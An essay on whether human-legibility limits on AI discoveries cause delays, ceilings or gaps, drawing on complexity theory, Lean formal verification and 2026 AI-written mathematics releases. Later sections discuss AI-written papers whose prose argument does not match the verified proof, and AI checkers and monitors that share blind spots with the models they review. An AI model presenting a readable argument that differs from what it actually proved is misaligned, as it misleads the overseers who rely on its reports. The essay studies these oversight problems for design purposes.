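Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six pictures that users had bred and tried to evolve them again with the same software, but with a program choosing which images to keep by scoring how closely they resembled the target. The search reproduced the simpler pictures only with much larger networks than necessary, and it failed to reproduce the more complex ones. Stanley argues in a set of slides that a more accurate score would do even worse, because the intermediate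 images that lead to a picture of a skull don't look like a skull.

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested a search that rewarded only novelty. It did significantly better on maze navigation and two-legged walking than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal.

These experiments tested the effect of having a goal, but a legibility rule doesn't require artifacts to resemble one. Picbreeder is even some evidence that human filters can work, because people chose every ancestor of the skull. But liking a picture is much easier than learning from a proof, so a legibility filter would reject far more.

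For a filter to leave a gap, some readable discovery must depend on an unreadable step, and sixteenth-century algebra provides a real case. The formula for solving cubic equations, applied to x³ = 15x + 4, gives

$$x=\sqrt[3]{2+\sqrt{-121}}+\sqrt[3]{2-\sqrt{-121}}.$$

In 1572 Rafael Bombelli applied the known formula for cubic equations to x³ = 15x + 4. The formula gave the solution as a sum of two cube roots, both containing the square root of a negative number. Mathematicians of the time didn't know what such a root could be, but Bombelli calculated with it anyway. He found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. Anyone can check this answer, since 4³ and 15 × 4 + 4 both equal 64. A rule against steps that nobody understood would have stopped the calculation halfway. But it wouldn't have put the answer permanently out of reach, because someone could have found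 4 by trial and error, and mathematicians did eventually come to understand these numbers.

Whether a legibility requirement permanently blocks a discovery depends largely on how many routes lead to it. Suppose each step on a route has a 95 percent chance of being readable, independently of the others. A six-step route, about as long as the ones Pelleriti and colleagues recorded on mathematical tasks, would be fully readable 74 percent of the time. A 100-step route would be fully readable only 0.6 percent of the time. But if 1,000 independent 100-step routes led to the same discovery, the chance that at least one was fully readable would be over 99 percent. If all 1,000 passed through the same unreadable artifact, none would be fully readable.

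### Checking without understanding

Complexity theory provides a strong argument against a permanent cap, at least if the rule requires only that work be checkable. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power, choosing some of the questions at random. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

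Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE. IP contains the problems whose answers a verifier can check in this way in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex on a board of any size. Writing out the winning strategy could take far more pages than anyone could read, but the verifier can check the answer through a conversation of polynomial length.

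In a small example of the main technique, the prover claims that 3xy + x + 2y adds up to 9 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the two cases for y, leaving x as a variable, and sends the result, 5x + 2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 10, for which the formula gives 52. The prover sends the original expression with x = 10, which is 32y + 10. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 10 and 42, and confirms that they add up to 52.
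3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7, for which this formula gives 234. It then puts x = 10 and y = 7 into the original expression and also gets 234.

A prover that claimed the total was 10 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random x. The prover then has to defend that value with another false formula, and the verifier exposes it at the end by doing its own calculation. With 100 variables, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the exchange would take only 100 rounds. The full protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers manageable.

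At the end of an interactive proof, the verifier is confident that the total is right but has learned nothing about why. In the toy model, such proofs would let hard artifacts pass without ever raising k. They remove much of the reason to expect a ceiling under a checking rule, but have almost no bearing on a learnability rule.

Even for checking, the theorem assumes an idealized prover that can answer any of the verifier's queries. Answering them can require an enormous calculation, which a system that found its result through a lucky search may be unable to do. The claim also has to be mathematically exact, like "the first player can force a win from this position" rather than "this drug is safe". When Kirchner and colleagues trained real networks on a version of this idea, training failed if the verifier was too weak.

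### Concepts that make hard things easy

A better defence of learnability is that new concepts shorten old work. Writing one million as a row of strokes takes a million strokes, while decimal notation takes seven digits. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that all of human mathematics works like this, and tests the idea on MathLib, a Lean library of more than 460,000 definitions and theorems.

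They compared the length of each entry as written with its length after repeatedly replacing terms with their definitions until only basic terms remained. They also counted the layers of definitions each entry depended on. At almost any depth, down to about 300 layers, the typical entry as written was between 50 and 120 tokens long. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest entry came to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. The right concepts let a mathematician read in a minute what would otherwise take more symbols than there are atoms in the universe.

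In the toy model, a good concept would lower the difficulty of many artifacts at once. If it lowered them all by 3, the observer that stalled at level 13 could learn the artifact that used to be at 16. The observer that can't get past level 15 could learn artifacts that used to be at 20, but it would still have a ceiling. Removing that ceiling would take an endless supply of such concepts.

The supply of useful abbreviations may depend on the subject. Aksenov and colleagues compare two mathematical models of a proof. In the first, only the number of times each symbol appears matters, and a few well-chosen abbreviations shorten expressions exponentially, as decimal notation does for numbers. In the second, the order of the symbols matters too, and even a much larger stock of abbreviations shortens the hardest expressions by no more than a constant factor, because there are far too many expressions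 for the available short names. MathLib's entries behave as the first model predicts, from which Aksenov and colleagues infer that human mathematics is a small and unusually compressible part of all formal mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) discusses the same contrast and adds that mathematicians seem to find it harder to build a self-contained set of reusable lemmas in analysis than in algebra.

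MathLib's compressibility supports both sides. People wrote MathLib, decided what belonged in it, and divided long arguments into manageable pieces, so its compressibility reflects their choices and how they organised the work. A machine might choose different mathematics. If a subject couldn't be compressed, people would reach a real limit, although a machine would also have trouble building on results it couldn't summarise.

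*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) provides early evidence from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs. Aryal calculated how much shorter each fully written-out proof could be if it proved every repeated piece once and reused it, and what share of that saving the actual proof achieved. The AI-written proofs achieved 31 percent of the possible saving, and MathLib's achieved 73 percent. If a fully written-out proof had 1,000 steps and could shrink to 400, the AI-written version would have 814 steps and the MathLib version 562. Among proofs that called no automated tools, the shares were 55 percent for the AI-written proofs and 86 percent for MathLib's.

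Aryal also found that intermediate claims lengthened 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13 percent of MathLib's. But apart from the effects of automation, OpenAI's proofs were no more compressible than MathLib's. Much of their extra length therefore seems to come from how the AI wrote them, and a person or a better model could remove it. In that case, a legibility requirement would delay discovery rather than cap it permanently. However, removing repetition is easier than inventing a concept, and Aryal compiled all the proofs against MathLib, so the proofs could use definitions that people had already made.

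### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch makes the broadest argument against a permanent cap. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any other being could understand.

His argument draws on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If understanding is a kind of computation that human brains can perform, a superhuman mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can use tools to extend both.

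People lack that time and memory, though. The long proof of Boolos's theorem has only easy steps, but it is too long for anyone to read. Being able to carry out any computation also doesn't establish that people can understand anything that can be understood. With enough paper, a patient clerk could do all of AlphaZero's calculations by hand and learn nothing about chess. A defender of Deutsch could reply that people understand by inventing explanations and criticising them, which the clerk isn't doing. That is a reasonable account of understanding, but the defender would still have to show that people can invent every explanation they might need.

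Hughes and colleagues use Deutsch's term "universal explainer" differently, to mean an automated system that can keep producing better explanations as an open-ended system's behaviour grows more complex. They consider building one a sizeable challenge. Even if Deutsch is right about people, someone or something still has to find the explanation.

If people are universal explainers, a learnability rule does not permanently limit what can be discovered. It could still delay discoveries for a very long time, and could leave gaps if artifacts were deleted under it before people had time to understand them.

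### Assumptions that could be tested

| Outcome | What has to be true | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | People can keep learning harder artifacts, and there is always another one within reach | How learning time changes from one artifact to the next |
| Ceiling | People stop improving, and new concepts, notes and tools don't help | Whether learners still fail at the same point when they get more time and better notation |
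| Gap | Every route to a learnable artifact passes through an unlearnable one, and the rule deletes it | How often learnable artifacts have unlearnable ancestors, and whether filtered searches still find them |

A legibility requirement seems almost certain to delay some discoveries, because people need time to learn. The case for a permanent ceiling is weaker, since it holds for a single observer with fixed memory and concepts, but nobody has shown that a community able to invent new concepts must reach one. Gaps in what gets discovered are the easiest to avoid, because they depend on designers choosing a rule that deletes stepping stones to later discoveries.

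Gaps are also the easiest to study. Program searches can record the ancestry of each program they produce. Researchers could run a search without a legibility filter, pick out the final programs that people can learn from, and check their ancestors for unreadable programs. Suppose there were 100 such final programs, and 30 had an unreadable ancestor. The filter would have blocked the routes that led to those 30, but other routes might exist. To find out, the researchers could repeat the search many times with the filter on and count how many programs it found that were as good as those 30.

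A long delay is harder to tell apart from a ceiling. If experts took 10, 11 and 12 weeks to learn successive artifacts, that would suggest a tolerable delay, while 10, 20 and 40 weeks would be a warning. Either trend could change if somebody found a better concept. No finite experiment can fully confirm Deutsch's claim or prove that people will never get past a certain point.

Mathematicians have proved the speed-up theorems and IP = PSPACE, but how often real discoveries resemble the cases those theorems describe is still an open question. Researchers could investigate this by giving experts a sample of unreadable machine proofs, letting them introduce any definitions they like, and counting how many of the proofs become short enough to teach.

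## Can the requirement be loosened as understanding grows?

A limit set at what experts can follow today will be too strict once they have learned more, but designers who loosen it too early lose the protection it was meant to provide. They have to decide what evidence would justify a change and what counts as following an artifact, which could mean reading it unaided, reading it with an AI assistant, or just knowing that a computer has verified it.

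### Five rules for one search

Suppose a system searches for faster ways to sort a company's records. It finds each algorithm by modifying the one before, and each comes with a Lean proof that it sorts correctly.

| Algorithm | Time to sort the records | Who can follow it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 seconds | Experts, unaided |
| B | 80 seconds | Experts who have studied A |
| C | 70 seconds | Experts with an AI assistant |
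| D | 50 seconds | Nobody |
| E | 40 seconds | Experts who have studied A |

The company could adopt any of five rules.

| Rule | Fastest algorithm it can use | What it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the limit at what unaided people understand now | A | Any expert can check and repair it | The limit stays put after people have learned more |
| Raise the limit when people pass a test on earlier artifacts | B | Trained experts can check and repair it | The test is too easy |
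| Let AI assistants extend the observer | C | Experts can check it while they have the assistant | The assistant misses a flaw |
| Accept verified artifacts that nobody understands | D, then E | Whatever the theorem states is true | The theorem leaves out something important |
| Allow illegible steps but require legible final outputs | E | Trained experts can check and repair what they use | D does harm inside the search, or E never turns up |

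Any rule that discards what people can't follow stops this search at C or earlier, so it never reaches E, even though E is easier to understand than C. But I built the example to include E. If the search had found nothing readable after D, the company would have ended up with B by requiring legible final outputs, or D by accepting verified algorithms.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians faced a real version of this choice after 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT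 Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean version. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. None of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, and OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalized results might have problems.

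Readability was a separate complaint. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Some of this is probably fixable. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that people at OpenAI edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable. The company has also promised better exposition in future releases.

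Several of the results are new algorithms, and they show that a verified but unexplained result can be worth little. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes one for multiplying large matrices. The number of steps it needs for two n × n matrices grows no faster than about n^2.25, compared with the previous record of about n^2.37. For n = 10,000, that would cut the work to about a third, all else equal. But the formula ignores constant factors, and nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

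A new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals, is a more extreme case. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives its running time as n times the logarithm of n to the power 0.9999999999999, compared with a power of 1 for the familiar method. On a billion inputs, that formula saves less than a billionth of the work. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm soon, but he does expect that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all these papers, they could do new things with them, some of practical value. A rule that accepts verified algorithms without requiring people to understand them would therefore give people almost nothing from this one, because its value is in the idea.

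OpenAI's outside advisers on the release took a similar view. They called publication a first step and not the end of human understanding, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Tao went further in a lecture at Caltech three days after the release. He said that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

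OpenAI has also tried something close to a release condition. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Mathematicians complain that this kind of secrecy makes errors more likely, because the people best able to find a mistake may not be on the committee.

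The release is only a partial guide to open-ended systems, because people chose the 4,000 problems.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Mathematicians turned to formal checking partly because some proofs had become too large for referees to check. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the journal's referees could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check the proof.

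Even when Lean's kernel, its core checking program, accepts a proof, people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Suppose the company's theorem is that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. If the theorem also requires the output to contain exactly the same records as the input, that program fails, but the theorem still doesn't cover speed or whether the program copies the records to somebody else.

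Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to judge machine-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists his four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

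For the first question, Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice that mistake because no proof of a false statement will compile. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, since the proof then compiles and everything looks fine.

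Buzzard estimates that around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "verified" would be wrong about roughly one in eight. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

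Even reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions on the list. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense for a complete list, because if one group's definition were wrong, the real group would normally be missing and the theorem would be false. A proof is not similar evidence for a statement like "this algorithm is safe", because a definition of "safe" that is too weak makes the statement easier to prove.

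In Buzzard's account, human experts carefully check what goes into the Lean library MathLib, so mathematicians can trust its definitions. A second Lean library, Tau Ceti, which holds Axiom's statement, is AI-generated, and its definitions still need that check. Keeping the libraries separate lets machines write any amount without weakening the definitions that people rely on, though important definitions have to wait for somebody to read them.

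Because of a trusted library, people know what the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis establishes without having read it. MathLib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, written before the proof existed, and two independent programs confirmed that the 17 million lines of code prove exactly that statement. According to Lean's documentation, one of these programs, Comparator, takes a file containing the theorem with its proof left blank, a second file containing the proposed solution, and a list of permitted axioms. The main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and dozens of people have compiled the code, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

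Bugs in the kernel are a smaller worry. Lean has had one that could have let it accept a false proof, but as Hindustan Times explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug. Running these checks takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

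Formal verification can add relatively little to the time a developer's system needs. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalize and verify the result, or 19 percent more. This is a single case, and elapsed hours may be a poor guide to the computation used.

Lean doesn't certify that a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that experts who studied an earlier OpenAI paper found that two of its most exciting results used existing ideas without citing them properly. A bigger difficulty is that an open-ended system can invent its own questions, and nobody would have written trusted statements of these beforehand, as people did for the Riemann Hypothesis long before any machine proved it. People would have to check the system's own definitions, as they still do for the sporadic groups.

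### When the paper and the proof differ

Publishing a readable paper beside an unreadable verified proof can mislead people, because the paper's argument may be wrong even when the proof is valid. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect argument for the true claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the argument that a person would have read was still wrong.

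Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. To bound a certain number of derivatives of one function, the paper uses four more derivatives of another, while the Lean code uses five more. Another estimate differs in its statement and its proof. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

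This matters for a rule that requires legible final outputs. Readers would learn from one argument but trust it because a computer had checked a different one. This is the formal version of a translator that keeps the solver's answer but replaces its method.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. That result covers every possible ambiguity in every possible text, so people can still match one paper to one Lean proof, lemma by lemma, as Bastounis and colleagues did for parts of the Navier–Stokes paper. A release rule should require that comparison as well as the Lean certificate.

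### An assistant that makes the same mistakes

AI assistants can already extend what people can check. On 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with help from AI models.

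But a person wrote that draft. When one model checks another model's work, both may miss the same flaws. Suppose an assistant misses 10 percent of flawed algorithms. If three assistants make independent mistakes, all three will miss a flawed algorithm only 0.1 percent of the time. If they all miss the same ones, the figure stays at 10 percent, and the company gains nothing by paying for the two extra assistants.

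A case from February 2026 suggests that this can happen. OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that an internal model and ChatGPT exchanged messages during the process, partly for verification. Experts later judged that one of the solutions OpenAI had been confident about was incorrect. We don't know whether ChatGPT examined the faulty step, so the two models may have shared a blind spot, or ChatGPT may just not have checked that step.

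However, models from one company don't always agree. When the writer for Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's October papers, the reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Someone who can't follow the paper can't tell whether Sol found an error that OpenAI missed or rejected a correct result, in which case a company relying on Sol would have thrown away a discovery.

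Bastounis and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches in the Navier–Stokes paper, and it found the one about derivatives. But they had told it which lemma worried them, and they traced the mismatch through the code themselves. It worked well as an assistant to experts who already suspected a problem, which is a weaker result than finding the problem for people who suspected nothing.

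Using a different kind of checker reduces the risk of shared errors. Lean's kernel follows fixed rules, so it rejects invalid arguments that a language model might accept because they sound persuasive. This helps only with errors a formal proof can expose. For the rest, the company could use models that different developers trained on different data, then measure how often they miss the same flaws, which is more useful to know than each model's individual accuracy.

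### Pressure from competitors

A developer may also loosen its limit because a rival is ahead, but attribute the change to better understanding. Competition between AI companies in mathematics gives some reason to worry about this. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing to run its model on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI's advisers had urged companies to disclose the model and prompts behind their results, but OpenAI didn't name the model, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. People outside the companies hurried too. Vakil posted Masullo's draft a year earlier than planned, on the same day as Alpöge's announcement.

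None of them had adopted a legibility limit, so these cases show haste in publishing, not the abandonment of a limit. They suggest that a company in a race wouldn't keep a limit for long if it could change it privately and at its own discretion. The company could commit to a limit by publishing the tests and pass marks before the system produces the artifacts, and by letting outsiders run the tests. It could still break the commitment, but the breach would be public.

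Strict limits may also send work to less careful developers. Navier–Stokes shows that one company's restraint might achieve little. OpenAI published its solution on 8 September. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on 20 November. Tao described their written proof as readable but incomplete. If OpenAI had withheld its result until people understood it, the world might have waited only ten more weeks for a solution.

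That doesn't show that the next developer would be less careful, and if developers applied the objection to every safety measure, it would rule them all out. I think the objection is more useful for choosing a rule than for deciding whether to have one. A rule that allows illegible steps inside a contained search gives up less capability than one that deletes them, so a developer gains less by abandoning it. The objection also supports a rule that binds all developers at once.

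### Results that nobody can revise

Suppose the company adopts D and later wants its records sorted by date and then by name. Nobody knows which part of D to change. The company can ask the system for another algorithm, but only if it still has access to the system and can describe what it wants.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*, some mathematicians have a similar concern about the October papers. They fear that the field can't build on results when nobody knows how the model reached them. Aaronson points out that people could also let AI models understand and apply the ideas. Progress might continue, but people would then depend on the models for every later change.

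A formal proof helps a little. An engineer could edit D, try to repair the proof, and run Lean again to check whether the new program still sorts correctly. This makes trial and error safer, but the engineer still has to work out what to try. The company could also keep B in working order as a fallback. If D failed, sorting would take 80 seconds instead of 50, which is a small drawback compared with not sorting at all.

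Dependence may also be temporary. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments in his own proof, and researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft guide to the methods. A company that used D could likewise set a deadline for somebody to explain it, and go back to B if nobody did.

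### What would justify a higher limit?

The passage of time alone is poor evidence that understanding has grown. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians before awarding its million-dollar prize for the Riemann Hypothesis. But Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* wrote that if the Lean code held up, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The proof could therefore meet the institute's conditions and still be as opaque as it is now.

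Prediction is a better test, and it follows from the definition of learnability. Before the company raises its limit from B to C, examiners could ask experts which inputs will make C run slowly or fail. Experts who have studied A and B should do clearly better than those who haven't. The examiners should fix the measure of error in advance, as Hughes and colleagues require of an observer. Otherwise, they could choose whichever features the experts happened to predict well. They would also have to repeat the test because, as Sheth and colleagues argue, a judgment about one artifact may not hold for later ones.

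Someone can predict well from surface patterns, so the experts should also have to find errors that the examiners have planted. If reviewers miss a share p of errors, they will catch all n planted ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a perfect score leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, set

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Reviewers who caught all 30 planted errors could still be missing almost 10 percent of errors. To show that they miss less than 1 percent, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

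Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones, as they were for the weak monitor that Roytburg and colleagues tested. OpenAI's repository has some real errors to test with, because the company keeps earlier versions of its papers public. Researchers could mix the original versions of the 14 revised papers with sound papers and see which ones reviewers questioned. Some of those revisions only clarified conditions. Even if all 14 papers had contained real errors and reviewers had caught every one, reviewers could still be missing up to 19 percent of real errors in general.

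The examiners should decide where to plant errors based on the rule. If the company accepts verified artifacts, Lean will catch mistakes in the proof, so the examiners should plant theirs in the definitions and the theorem, for example by deleting the condition that a sorting program must return the same records. If experts work with an assistant, the most informative errors are ones the assistant misses, because experts who catch those are still checking for themselves.

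The last test is whether people can reuse an idea without the system or the assistant. Experts who have learned B should be able to adapt it to sort by date and then name. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an earlier AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points has already inspired further work. That would be good evidence of understanding if people did the work unaided, but weaker evidence if they asked a model to do it.

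This much testing is practical for a company that sorts its records every day, but not for every discovery. If reviewers spent an hour on each of 300 planted errors for each of OpenAI's 372 families of results, they would need 111,600 hours, or about 56 years of one person's full-time work. Examiners would have to test a sample and assume the remaining artifacts were similar, and that assumption gets weaker the more novel the system's work is.
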